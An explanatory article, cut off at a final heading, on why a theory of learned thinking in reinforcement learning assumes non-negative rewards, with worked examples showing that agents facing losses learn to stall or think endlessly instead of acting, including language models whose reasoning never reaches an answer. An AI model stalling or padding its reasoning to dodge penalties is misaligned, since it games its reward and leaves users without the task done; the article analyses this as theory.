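# Negative rewards and stalling: why reinforcement learning theory assumes non-negative rewards

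## What are rewards, discounting and steps that do nothing?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes steps in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each step. Training changes the program so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers have used this method to train programs to play video games, simulated robots to walk and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots.

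An agent can take some steps that don't change the world around it. A game character can stand still, and a language model can write another line of private reasoning before it answers. Hanna and Corrado (2025) present a theory of how agents learn to think in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*. They had to assume that no reward is negative, because an agent facing only losses would keep thinking instead of acting. How far does that incentive extend beyond their proofs, and do agents that face penalties put off acting?

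### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right, with a wall at the left end and a charging dock in cell 10. At each step the robot can move one cell left or right, or stand still. Entering cell 10 gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Hanna and Corrado illustrate their theory with a corridor of the same length. Murphy's book-length overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works through a shorter one with three cells between two exits.

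The robot's position is the state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a step in each state. The rule may be fixed ("always move right") or involve chance ("move right nine times in ten, otherwise stand still"). One run of the task, from the start to the dock, is an episode. The dock is a terminal state, so the episode ends there. By convention, nothing after that counts. Murphy describes a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward.

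An episode can also stop because time runs out. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced what became a standard platform for training agents on games for the Atari 2600 console. In its experiments, an episode ended when the game did or after five minutes of play (18,000 frames), whichever came first. Without a time limit, a robot whose policy is to stand still would never finish an episode.

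The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards shrunk. How much they shrink depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that researchers write as γ (gamma). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the agent's current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The return now also equals r₀ plus γ times the return from the next step onwards, a shorter form of the same sum that is useful in proofs.

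A robot that starts in cell 7 and always moves right reaches the dock in three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. From cell 1, the reward arrives on the ninth step and is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Discounting shrinks losses by the same factor as gains, so a reward of −1 for reaching the dock would count as −0.81 from cell 7.

According to Murphy, discounting keeps the return finite when an episode might go on for ever, and it favours early rewards, which generally makes the agent reach its goal sooner. This preference can be slight: with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. One can also interpret γ as the assumed probability that the run continues at each step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a one-in-ten chance that it ends at the next step.

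At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the robot has something to gain only when it is next to the dock. At γ = 1 the dock is worth 1 from every cell, however long the robot takes to get there, so it has no reason to hurry. Atari researchers judge their agents by the undiscounted score, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents generally do better when they maximise the discounted sum, which also discourages them from postponing points.

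The value of a state, V, is the return that an agent can expect on average from that state under a given policy. It depends on the policy, so cell 7 has a value of 0.81 under "always move right" and 0 under "always stand still". The optimal value is the highest that any policy achieves. For cell 7 this is 0.81, because no route to the dock takes fewer than three steps.

A designer can change all the rewards without changing the corridor's layout or the robot's possible moves, and the best policy might then be quite different. In shortest-path problems, Murphy sets the reward at −1 for every step until the goal, so longer routes lose more in total. A designer could also attach a penalty to the dock or reward the robot for standing still.

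### Steps that leave the world alone

When the robot stands still, it takes a non-acting step, meaning one that changes nothing outside the agent. Atari games have an explicit action for this. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. One of them is the no-op (short for "no operation"), with the stick centred and the button up. The game keeps running at 60 frames a second during a no-op. The platform usually computes the reward as the change in the game's score from one frame to the next, so the reward for a no-op is zero unless something else in the game changes the score.

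A no-op is often a good move. Machado and colleagues built a version of the platform that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. They give the example of *Q\*bert*, in which a character hops around a pyramid and can lose a life with one wrong hop. An agent can switch to a no-op before it lands near the edge, so that a repeated hop is unlikely to carry it over. Stalling refers only to repeating no-ops or other pointless steps instead of doing the task.

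In Tennis, an agent can stall by not serving. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the platform, explains in its documentation that the players move around the court but no point begins, and no reward arrives, until the agent presses the fire button. An agent that only ever chooses the no-op will therefore never win or lose a point. Bellemare and colleagues had already noticed that an agent could prolong a match indefinitely by refusing to serve, and they cited this case to explain why their platform lets researchers cap the number of frames.

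A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats each token as an action, the prompt plus everything the model has written so far as the state, and the complete response as an episode. The reward typically comes once, at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer, and every token before that gets 0.

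Many models now write reasoning between special markers before the answer, and the grading program checks only what comes after. Hanna and Corrado treat the tokens that the grader ignores as thoughts, and they call a decision process that allows both thoughts and ordinary actions a thought MDP (for "Markov decision process", the standard mathematical model of an agent taking steps for reward). A thought earns no reward and adds nothing to the answer, but it stays in the text that the model works from, so it can change what the model writes next. Delay usually doesn't reduce the reward here either. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, so a correct answer counts the same after ten thousand tokens as after a hundred.

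Thoughts always have zero reward in Hanna and Corrado's theory, but reinforcement learning doesn't require this. The designer sets the reward for one non-acting step, called the waiting reward or w. The Farama Foundation's two-player version of Tennis takes a point from a player who has not served within three seconds, then restarts the clock, to prevent one side from stalling the game forever.

In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a classic exercise in which a car must reach a flag on top of a hill, every timestep gives a reward of −1. One of the three available actions is "Don't accelerate", and it receives the same −1 as the other two. It doesn't hold the car in place, because gravity still acts on the car, and the gravity constant in the equations of motion is two and a half times the engine constant.

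Waiting can also earn reward. The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in the Farama Foundation's collection, receives 1 by default for every timestep it stays "healthy", which roughly means upright. It receives more for moving forward and loses a little for the effort in its joints. A hopper that balanced on the spot would therefore collect nearly 1 per step.

The reward for a non-acting step is separate from what happens in the environment during that step. Hanna and Corrado assume that the environment stands still while the agent thinks, which they consider reasonable for writing text or playing board games but a problem for driving a car. The same game can stand still or keep running while the agent does not act. In *AtariBench* (2026), a test of how well models that handle both images and text play Atari games, the game pauses while the model works out its move. Long deliberation therefore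 uses no game time, but a no-op does.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used versions of *Frogger* and *Snake* that don't wait for the model to finish reasoning. The game advances after a set number of tokens, with an empty move if the model hasn't chosen one. A model trained on games that did wait lost at least 97% of its reward as the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, typically because it was still reasoning when a move was due. Thinking for too long can therefore greatly reduce a model's total reward when the game keeps moving, even if the reward for waiting is zero.

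### How agents learn from rewards

An agent starts without knowing the values in its environment, so it has to estimate them. In one simple method, Monte Carlo estimation, the agent plays out an episode under its current policy. For each state it visited, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and moves its estimate slightly towards that sum. It then shifts its policy towards the steps with the highest estimated return and repeats the cycle many times. Other methods adjust the policy directly by making steps that did better than a baseline more likely and steps that did worse less likely. A sampled step's advantage is its result minus the baseline. For language models, the baseline is often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

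Suppose the only reward in the corridor is 1 at the dock, and the robot's policy is to move right. Cell 7 then has a value of 0.81, which we use as the baseline. If the robot stands still once before continuing, it reaches the dock one step later, and its return is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Standing still therefore has an advantage of about −0.08, which makes it slightly worse than moving right. A step to the left wastes two steps, because the robot has to come back, so its advantage is about −0.15. Training would make both steps rarer and would push harder against the step to the left.

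All these estimates depend on the agent's current behaviour. A robot that still wanders back and forth will have a low estimate for cell 7, because the estimate averages over its wandering, and it may give a low estimate to a step that a better-trained robot would rate highly. Similarly, the return a language model can expect from answering depends on its current error rate. If it gets most answers wrong and wrong answers carry a penalty, that return can be negative even for a question it could later learn to solve. Saying that an agent "expects a loss" means only that its estimated return from acting is negative. An agent "prefers" to wait when its estimate for the non-acting step is higher, or when training has shifted probability towards that step.

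## Why would an agent that expects a loss prefer to wait?

Discounting shrinks future losses as well as future gains, so an agent that can delay a loss without penalty improves its return with each step it waits, and it does best by never acting. The agent does better to act if the penalty for waiting is large enough, or if acting leads to a large enough gain.

### The condition for waiting

Let V be the value of acting now, including everything that follows from it. The agent can instead take a non-acting step, which pays w and changes nothing, so that acting is still worth V afterwards. (A thought that helps the agent choose better would raise V, and the calculation leaves such thoughts out.) An agent that waits k steps and then acts receives w k times and then V, with the usual discounting:

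w + γw + … + γᵏ⁻¹w + γᵏV = w(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏV

The right-hand side replaces the sum of the w terms with the standard formula for a geometric series. As k grows, γᵏ approaches zero, so an agent that never acts gets w/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the waiting reward.

Subtracting V gives the gain from waiting k steps instead of acting at once:

(1 − γᵏ) × (w/(1 − γ) − V)

The first factor is positive for any delay, so the sign depends only on the second. Acting at once is best exactly when V exceeds w/(1 − γ). If V is lower, any delay helps, and a longer delay helps more because the first factor grows with k.

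In Hanna and Corrado's theory, a thought has a reward of zero, so w/(1 − γ) is also zero and only the sign of V matters. This is true even if thoughts take less time than actions. Hanna and Corrado discount both equally, but they mention that if a thought takes a tenth as long as an action, the designer could discount it by the tenth root of γ, which is about 0.99 when γ = 0.9. Ten thoughts would then shrink a loss of 1 only to 0.9. The agent would gain more slowly from waiting, but it would still get 0 by never acting.

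### Why one delay leads to another

Suppose that acting brings a loss of 1, waiting has a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Acting now is worth −1, and acting after one wait is worth −0.9. The value rises to about −0.35 after ten waits and about −0.01 after forty-four, while never acting is worth exactly 0.

We can read the discount factor γ as the chance that the run continues at each step. A later loss then counts for less because the run may end before the agent takes it. If γ is 0.9 and acting brings a loss of 1, an agent that waits ten steps has about a 35% chance of still being in the run when it acts, so waiting reduces its expected loss from 1 to about 0.35.

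After those ten waits, the world is unchanged and the loss from acting is a full 1 again, because it was worth −0.35 only from ten steps earlier. The agent again compares −1 for acting now with −0.9 for waiting one step, so it still prefers to wait.

Even at the start, waiting eleven steps is better for the agent than waiting ten, and for every plan that includes acting there is a better plan that acts later. Only never acting has no better alternative. The agent can therefore stall without changing its mind, unlike a person who procrastinates, who often plans to act tomorrow and then decides not to. An agent whose policy depends only on the state of the world also can't wait exactly ten times. If its rule is to wait in this state, and waiting leaves the state unchanged, it will wait forever.

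The theory of optimal stopping, which studies the best time to take an action, has a general version of this result. In the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, someone observes a sequence of random quantities and can stop at any point to collect a payoff, which may be negative. A complete statement of the problem also includes a payoff for never stopping. Crocce's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Stopping for Strong Markov Processes* (2012), sets that payoff to zero, so stopping is never optimal while the payoff for stopping is negative. Replacing every negative payoff with zero doesn't change the solution. If no payoff is ever positive, the highest achievable value is zero, which the person gets by never stopping.

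Palczewski and Stettner (2014), in *Infinite horizon stopping problems with (nearly) total reward criteria*, give an example that matches the loss of 1 above. The agent receives −1 whenever it stops, and the discount rate is constant and positive, so the only optimal choice is never to stop.

Crocce's result also covers payoffs that change on their own, such as the profit from selling a share. An agent that faces a loss today may then wait because it has a real chance of a gain later, unlike the agent in the example with a constant loss.

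### Individual losses and the value of acting

An investor can sometimes skip individual losses. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (2015) considers someone who can stop several times, with a minimum gap between stops, and who collects a separate payoff at each stop. Removing every stop with a negative payoff leaves a valid plan with a total payoff at least as high. An agent in the middle of a task usually can't skip losses this way, because it may have to accept early losses to reach a later gain.

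For example, suppose a task has three steps with rewards of −1, −1 and +10. With γ = 0.9, acting is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Waiting earns 0, so the agent should start at once, even though two of the three rewards are negative. If the last reward is +1 instead, acting is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09, and the agent should wait. The task is worth starting only if the final reward is above about 2.35.

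The discount factor γ can also change whether the agent acts or waits. With rewards of −1, −1 and +10, acting has a positive value only if γ is above about 0.37. Below that, the discounted +10 is too small to make up for the two losses before it.

V is an average, so a possible loss is not enough to make waiting better. Suppose waiting earns 0. If an action has a 60% chance of earning 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1, its value is 0.2, so the agent should act. With the chances reversed, the value is −0.2 and waiting is better.

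Stalling can also begin halfway through a task. Suppose the first step gives a reward of +1 and the second gives −5. Completing the task is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, but the agent can take the first step, collect 1 and then wait forever. The value of acting has to include the option of waiting later, so V is 1 and the agent starts. Hanna and Corrado's assumption that no reward is negative rules out all of these cases, along with tasks like −1, −1, +10, in which the agent has no incentive to stall.

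### When every step costs something

Many tasks give the agent a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so that it learns to hurry. Whether this works depends on the reward for waiting. Suppose that every move in the ten-cell corridor gives a reward of −1, including the move into the dock, and that reaching the dock adds nothing. From cell 7, the robot needs three moves, whose discounted rewards sum to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. If standing still gives a reward of 0, the robot does better by never moving, so the penalty makes it stall.

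If the robot also loses 1 for each step it stands still, never moving is worth −10. A trip of n moves is worth −10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is better than −10 for any n, so the robot should always set off. In *Mountain Car*, the car likewise loses 1 per timestep whether or not it accelerates.

With a smaller penalty for waiting, the robot's best choice can depend on where it starts. If standing still gives a reward of −0.2 per step, never moving is worth −2, so the robot should move if it starts in cell 8 or 9 but stay still if it starts further away.

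| Starting cell | Moves to the dock | Value of moving at once | Free waiting (worth 0) | Waiting costs 0.2 (worth −2) | Waiting costs 1 (worth −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | −1 | Wait | Move | Move |
| 8 | 2 | −1.9 | Wait | Move | Move |
| 7 | 3 | −2.71 | Wait | Wait | Move |
| 1 | 9 | −6.13 | Wait | Wait | Move |

Every value of moving listed in the table is negative, yet in the last column the robot should always move. Comparing V, the value of moving, with zero gives the right answer only when waiting carries no penalty. Adding a constant to every reward would change both V and the value of waiting, so it wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to stall.

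### Ties and undiscounted rewards

If waiting gives a reward of 0 and acting is worth exactly 0, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. It has no reason to prefer either, so its behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties. Hanna and Corrado exclude this case by also assuming that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state.

Without discounting (γ = 1), waiting any finite number of steps with zero reward doesn't reduce a later loss, but an agent can still avoid the loss by waiting forever. This case matters for language models because nearly all their training frameworks set γ to 1.

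An agent may fail to find that waiting is better. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is at no cost or leave at a cost of 1. Never leaving has a total cost of 0, the lowest possible. But suppose the agent's current policy is to leave. Policy iteration repeatedly calculates the value of the current policy and then switches to any better step. Leaving now costs 1, and staying for one step before following the policy also costs 1, so policy iteration finds a tie and may finish with the policy of leaving.

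With γ = 0.9, staying for one step would reduce the discounted loss to 0.9, so policy iteration would switch to staying. With γ = 1, an agent that learns from complete runs might also discover that it can avoid the loss by never leaving, if some of its runs reach a time limit before it leaves and end without the loss.

In Bertsekas's example, the equation that normally identifies the optimal cost has more than one solution. It sets the optimal cost equal to the smaller of two numbers: 1, which is the cost of leaving, and the optimal cost itself, which is the cost of staying. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies it.

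At γ = 1, whether the agent prefers to wait also depends on how the designer scores a run in which it never acts. Crocce's rule gives that run a payoff of zero. Palczewski and Stettner instead apply the stopping payoff at a cut-off time and take the limit as that time goes to infinity. Without discounting, a payoff of −1 stays at −1 however late the cut-off is, so under their rule the agent can't avoid the loss by waiting. With a constant positive discount rate, the late payoff shrinks towards zero, so both rules give 0. For a language model trained without discounting, the incentive to keep thinking therefore depends on the reward for a response that never reaches an answer.

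Without discounting, even a tiny cost for waiting can make waiting forever worse than accepting the loss. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, adds a small cost to every step before the end. A policy that never finishes then has an infinite cost, so it can't be optimal if the agent has some way to finish at a finite expected cost. In the example of staying or leaving, a cost of 0.001 per step makes leaving at once the best choice and raises the lowest total cost from 0 to 1.001.

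*Optimal Stopping and Applications* has a similar case, in which someone selling a house pays a fixed amount to see each new offer. A seller who never accepts one gets a payoff of minus infinity.

With discounting, a tiny penalty for each step of waiting may be too small to make the agent act. Even an endless series of penalties has a finite discounted total, which must exceed the loss from acting. For a loss of 1, the penalty per step must be more than 0.1 if γ = 0.9, or more than 0.01 if γ = 0.99.

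### Deadlines and a changing world

A deadline can force the agent to take the loss, but it doesn't make the agent act early. Suppose waiting gives zero reward, γ = 0.9 and the agent must act after at most ten waits. Its best plan is to use all ten, which discounts a loss of 1 to about 0.35. If the episode ends at the deadline with no penalty, the agent should wait until then and never act.

A designer could add a penalty for missing the deadline. If the penalty comes one step after the agent's last chance to act, it has to be larger than about 1.11 to make acting worthwhile at that point. Even with a much larger penalty, the agent would still wait until its last chance, because each step of waiting makes the discounted loss smaller. Without discounting, it would have no preference between acting early and acting late.

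All of this assumes that waiting doesn't change the reward for acting. Suppose the loss starts at 1 and grows by 20% with each step. After one wait it is 1.2, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 1.08. That is still more than 1, so an agent that has to act eventually should act now. An agent that never has to act should still wait for ever, because it then gets 0. An agent that expects a gain may also delay, if the gain grows quickly enough.

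The agent can also suffer losses while it waits. If it loses 0.05 per step, waiting forever is worth −0.5, which is better than losing 1 by acting. If it loses 0.2 per step, waiting forever is worth −2, so it should act at once. A single large loss at a known time sets a deadline. If a car will hit an obstacle in ten steps and braking has a small fixed penalty, a driving agent that discounts future rewards should brake at the last moment that still avoids the crash.

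## What does the non-negative reward assumption do in the theory of learned thinking?

Hanna and Corrado's theory is about thoughts that help an agent act better. Assuming that no reward is negative removes another reason to think, which is to put off a loss. An agent with that reason could learn to think more and more without improving at its task, and their main theorem would then be false.

### The thought MDP

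Hanna and Corrado ask when model-free reinforcement learning leads to thinking. A model-free agent learns directly from its rewards, without predicting how its environment will respond. The company DeepSeek had trained a language model this way, rewarding it for solving mathematics problems, and the model began writing out long reasoning before its answers. This is puzzling because reasoning earns no reward and doesn't change the outside world.

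An ordinary Markov decision process has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule p for how actions change the state, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. The thought MDP adds a set of thought states T, a set of thought actions C and a rule p_T for how thought actions change the thought state. The full model is the tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ, T, C, p_T⟩.

A thought state, written τ (tau), is what the agent currently has in mind. For a language model, it is the reasoning written so far. An episode starts in some environment state and some thought state, and at each step the agent chooses either an environment action or a thought action:

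- After an environment action, the agent receives the reward r(s, a) and the environment moves to its next state. The thought state stays the same.
- After a thought action, the agent receives 0 and the thought state changes. The environment stays the same.

The agent keeps taking steps, either thoughts or actions, until it reaches a terminal state. Each step multiplies all later rewards by γ. Hanna and Corrado note that this equal discounting discourages thinking, because a thought delays the reward without adding to it. This is true only when the agent expects a positive return.

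The policy chooses a step based on both the environment state and the thought state, so it amounts to a set of sub-policies, one for each thought state. A robot might move left in one thought state and right in another, and thinking lets it switch between the two.

Earlier designs often fixed the amount of thinking. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets an agent try out moves in a learned model of its environment, typically for 19 imaginary steps before each real one. The agent learns how to use those steps but can't add more, so it can't stall by thinking. A thought MDP has no such limit, and only the rewards give the agent a reason to stop thinking.

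### Three assumptions

Assumption 1, which is unrelated to the sign of the rewards, is that each thought leads to exactly one new thought state. It simplifies the proofs, and it is true of language models because adding a particular word to a text always produces the same longer text.

Assumption 2 is that rewards are non-negative, which Hanna and Corrado include to rule out thinking that only puts off a loss.

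The June 2025 version of the paper writes the non-negative reward assumption as r(s, a) > 0, which would also exclude rewards of zero. The assumption makes sense only as r(s, a) ≥ 0. Hanna and Corrado go on to study "goal" tasks, in which the reward is 1 in a goal state and 0 everywhere else, and these tasks would violate the strict inequality. The strict inequality would also make their third assumption unnecessary, because every action would already earn a positive reward.

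Assumption 3 is that a positive reward exists somewhere and that, from every state, some policy has a chance of reaching it in a finite number of steps. Without this, acting and thinking could both have a value of 0, for example if a wall cut the robot off from its charging dock. An optimal policy could then include thoughts, which Hanna and Corrado want to show is impossible.

Together, the second and third assumptions make the optimal value positive in every state, because the agent has some chance of a gain and there are no losses to cancel it. The third assumption isn't enough by itself. In the earlier task with rewards of −1, −1 and +1, the agent can certainly reach a positive reward, but starting the task is worth −1.09.

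Values can still be zero during training, even when the dock is within reach. If the robot's current policy is to always move left, every cell has a value of 0. In most cells, stepping right once and then following that policy is also worth 0, so the robot has no basis for choosing. In their next proof, Hanna and Corrado avoid the problem by treating a thought as selected only if it is strictly better than every action.

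### Where the proofs depend on the sign

Proposition 4 is that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. The proof supposes that an optimal policy does think in some state and derives a contradiction in three steps.

1. The policy must act eventually, because thoughts earn nothing. This step depends on the sign. An agent that never acts gets 0, which is worse than acting only if acting has a positive value.
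2. If the policy acts after k thoughts, its value at the start is γᵏ times its value at the moment it acts. This is true for gains and losses alike.
3. The agent would therefore do better to skip the thoughts and take the same action immediately. This step depends on the sign again, because removing the factor γᵏ raises a positive value but lowers a negative one.

(After skipping the thoughts, the agent continues in a different thought state. This doesn't matter, because the best achievable value is the same in every thought state.)

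If every way of acting brings a loss, the opposite of the proposition is true, because the optimal policy consists entirely of thoughts. The third step also requires γ < 1. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, an optimal policy can include any finite number of thoughts.

Assumption 2 is stronger than Proposition 4 requires. The proof works as long as the best policy has a positive value in every state, even if some rewards are negative. The task with rewards of −1, −1 and +10 meets this condition at γ = 0.9, because the best policy's value is 6.2 at the start, 8 after the first step and 10 after the second.

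Theorem 5 is harder to protect from negative rewards, because it concerns the policies an agent has during training, which may be far from the best. These policies come from policy iteration, which improves the current policy in rounds. Suppose the current policy acts in state s and thought state τ, and a round replaces that action with a thought leading to thought state τ′. According to the theorem, the current policy must have a higher value in τ′ than in τ. An agent therefore learns to think only when the thought takes it to a better sub-policy.

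Hanna and Corrado interpret a thought as a small policy improvement in a single state. They compare it to a game-playing program searching ahead to improve its next move, although a thought in their model involves no search.

The proof compares the thought with the action that the policy takes now. The current action is worth v(s, τ), by definition. The thought earns nothing and delays everything by one step, so it is worth γv(s, τ′). If improvement selects the thought, then:

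v(s, τ) < γv(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′)

The first inequality holds because the thought was worth more than the action, whatever the sign of v(s, τ′). The second drops the discount factor, which is valid only if v(s, τ′) is positive. Non-negative rewards guarantee this for every policy, because no return can be below zero. So v(s, τ) is at least 0, and since γv(s, τ′) is larger than v(s, τ), v(s, τ′) must be positive.

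If rewards can be negative, a poor policy can have a negative value even when the best policy has a positive one. In the −1, −1, +10 task, for example, a policy of taking the first two steps and then standing still is worth −1.9, although the best policy is worth 6.2. A condition on the optimal value would therefore be enough for Proposition 4 but not for Theorem 5. This is a good reason to put the assumption on the rewards themselves, even though it excludes many tasks that would cause no problems.

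### When a thought makes the agent act worse

A small example shows how the theorem fails. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has two actions, both of which end the episode, with rewards of −1 and −1.05. The agent's current policy takes the first action in thought state τ and the second in τ′. A thought moves the agent from either thought state to the other.

| Thought state | Action that loses 1 | Action that loses 1.05 | Thought |
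|---|---|---|---|
| τ | −1 (current choice) | −1.05 | 0.9 × −1.05 = −0.945 |
| τ′ | −1 | −1.05 (current choice) | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 |

In τ, the thought is worth more than either action, so policy improvement selects it, even though it leads to a sub-policy that loses more when the agent acts. If the agent then follows the current policy in τ′, its return rises from −1 to −0.945, but only because thinking delays the loss.

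The thought is also the best option in τ′. Policy improvement changes both choices in the same round, so the agent switches back and forth between the two thought states and never acts. Its return is then 0, the highest possible in this task.

Such loops can't arise when rewards are non-negative. Corollary 8 extends Theorem 5 to several thoughts in a row. If one round of improvement produces a chain of thoughts, each thought leads to a higher value than the last. The chain can't return to its starting state, because that state would need a higher value than its own. A language model's reasoning only gets longer, so it can't return to an earlier thought state whatever the rewards, and the equivalent of a loop would be a text that never reaches an answer.

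For both gains and losses, a thought beats the current action whenever v(s, τ′) is greater than v(s, τ)/γ. If the current value is 1 and γ is 0.9, the thought has to lead to a value above 1.11, an improvement of more than 11%. If the current value is −1, the thought only has to lead to a value above −1.11, so the agent will accept a sub-policy that is up to 11% worse. Discounting therefore discourages useless thinking when the agent expects a gain but encourages it when the agent expects a loss.

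### Why agents learn to think at all

Hanna and Corrado argue that training can produce thinking even if an optimal policy never thinks, because an agent starts training with an imperfect policy, and a thought can give it access to better behavior that the policy already contains. In their example, a robot in a ten-cell corridor has two thought states, τ₀ and τ₁. It always moves away from the goal in τ₀ and towards it in τ₁.

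Suppose the robot is in cell 7 and in thought state τ₀, with a reward of 1 for entering the dock in cell 10. Its current policy is worth 0 because the robot never reaches the dock. Taking one step to the right is also worth 0, because the robot would turn round again. Switching to τ₁ and walking to the dock is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. After one round of policy iteration, the robot thinks once and then walks to the dock.

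In later rounds, the robot learns to move right without thinking. This starts near the dock, where the correct move brings the reward soonest, and spreads to the rest of the corridor. In Hanna and Corrado's example, the robot still thinks in the cells far from the dock after four rounds, but after ten it no longer thinks in any cell.

Hanna and Corrado don't try this corridor with penalties, but the same calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the dock adds nothing, and each thought still gives 0. The first round goes as before. In cell 7, moving left forever is worth −10, while one thought followed by three moves to the dock is worth 0.9 × −2.71, or −2.44. The robot learns to think once and then walk to the dock.

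In the second round, walking to the dock from τ₁ is worth −2.71. If the robot first switches to τ₀, its new policy will switch it straight back, and it will walk to the dock two steps later. Thinking first is therefore worth 0.81 × −2.71, or about −2.20, so the robot now chooses to think in τ₁ as well. It thinks in both thought states and never moves again. The same happens in all nine cells.

| Policy in cell 7, starting in τ₀ | Reward of 1 at the dock | Each move costs 1 |
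|---|---|---|
| Before training | Moves left forever (0) | Moves left forever (−10) |
| After round 1 | Thinks once, then walks to the dock (0.73) | Thinks once, then walks to the dock (−2.44) |
| After round 2 | Thinks once, then walks to the dock (0.73) | Thinks forever (0) |
| After round 3 | Walks to the dock at once (0.81) | Thinks forever (0) |

(The table assumes that the robot keeps its current choice when two options tie.)

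After the first round, the two robots look the same to an observer, since both have learned a useful thought and both reach the dock. An agent that faces a penalty can therefore learn helpful thinking first and stalling later, even when the task layout and initial policy are the same.

With non-negative rewards, the theory also predicts when an agent should stop thinking. Another thought is worthwhile only if it raises the value by more than a factor of 1/γ, or more than about 11% at γ = 0.9 and about 1% at γ = 0.99. Hanna and Corrado contrast this with planning by search, where programmers usually let the program search as long as time allows.

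This rule also limits the length of a useful chain of thoughts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the agent would currently be right 5% of the time. Thinking could improve its accuracy at most twentyfold, so policy improvement could select at most 28 thoughts in a row at γ = 0.9 and 298 at γ = 0.99, with no limit at γ = 1.

All of this assumes that the agent knows the exact value of its policy. In practice, agents learn from sampled episodes, and an agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from. Hanna and Corrado also look at how thoughts affect exploration in goal tasks. Suppose the agent finds the goal at least 1% of the time with its first sub-policy and at least 50% of the time with its second, and has at least a 10% chance of switching to the second through a thought. It then has at least a 5% chance of reaching the goal by way of the thought. Because 5% is more than 1%,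 their Proposition 7 shows that thoughts reduce an upper bound on how hard the task is to learn.

### The two experiments

Theorem 5 predicts that training will encourage a language model to think if thinking already raises its expected return. Hanna and Corrado tested whether thinking does so in eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Tulu-2, Llama-2, Gemma-3 and Mistral families, using 1,000 problems that each involved adding five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the model had to continue directly after the equals sign. In the other, they first inserted working that reduced the problem step by step to a sum of two numbers.

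The inserted working helped every model. Accuracy was between 0% and 7.2% without it and between 28.5% and 96.1% with it. Qwen2.5-14B gained the most, rising from 0.9% to 95.2%. Bigger models didn't always benefit more. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 36.5%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 71.2%.

These results show that good thoughts raise a model's accuracy, which is the condition in the theorem. They are weaker evidence that a model would come up with such thoughts, because Hanna and Corrado supplied the correct partial sums and left only the last addition to the model. They also didn't train the models afterwards.

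The discount factor determines whether the inserted working would be worth the delay. In Hanna and Corrado's sample problem, the working contains 47 digits and symbols. If each counted as a step, a discount factor of 0.9 would reduce Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy of 96.1% to the equivalent of 0.7%, less than the 5.1% it gets without any working. With a factor of 0.99, the equivalent would be about 60%, well above 5.1%.

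In the second experiment, an agent did learn to think. It moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained it to imitate a player that kept announcing A or B at random. The player headed for the bottom right corner after an A and the top left after a B, so the agent learned to associate each letter with a destination.

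Hanna and Corrado then used reinforcement learning to train agents to visit the bottom right corner and then the top left one, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They compared four agents, one for each combination of having or lacking the earlier training and being able or unable to output letters. They ran each five times.

The agent that had both the earlier training and the letters learned much faster than the others. It learned to output A, walk to the bottom right corner, output B, and walk to the top left corner. The two agents without earlier training never learned the task, because they found the reward too rarely. The pretrained agent without letters learned, but slowly. A few moves in one direction could trigger the same habits as a letter, since the agent tended to keep going the way it had started.

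The successful agent output letters in about 30% of its steps at first and about 15% by the end, when it output roughly two letters per 14-step episode. It had therefore not reached the optimal policy of Proposition 4, which involves no thinking. To reach that policy, the agent would have to learn the whole route without prompting itself.

Both experiments used rewards of 0 and 1, so neither tests what happens when an agent faces a penalty. They support the claim that thinking depends on what the initial policy contains, but the only support for the danger that Assumption 2 excludes is mathematical.

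Researchers have since found that the initial policy has a similar effect when language models are trained. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), three models that could answer with or without a thinking stage were trained by reinforcement learning with that stage switched off. Their behaviour and internal activations still moved towards the thinking mode. The activations moved 56% of the way along the direction that separates the two modes in the largest model (8 billion parameters), and 21% in the smallest. Training apparently drew on a way of working that the models already had.

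### Thinking that doesn't delay the reward

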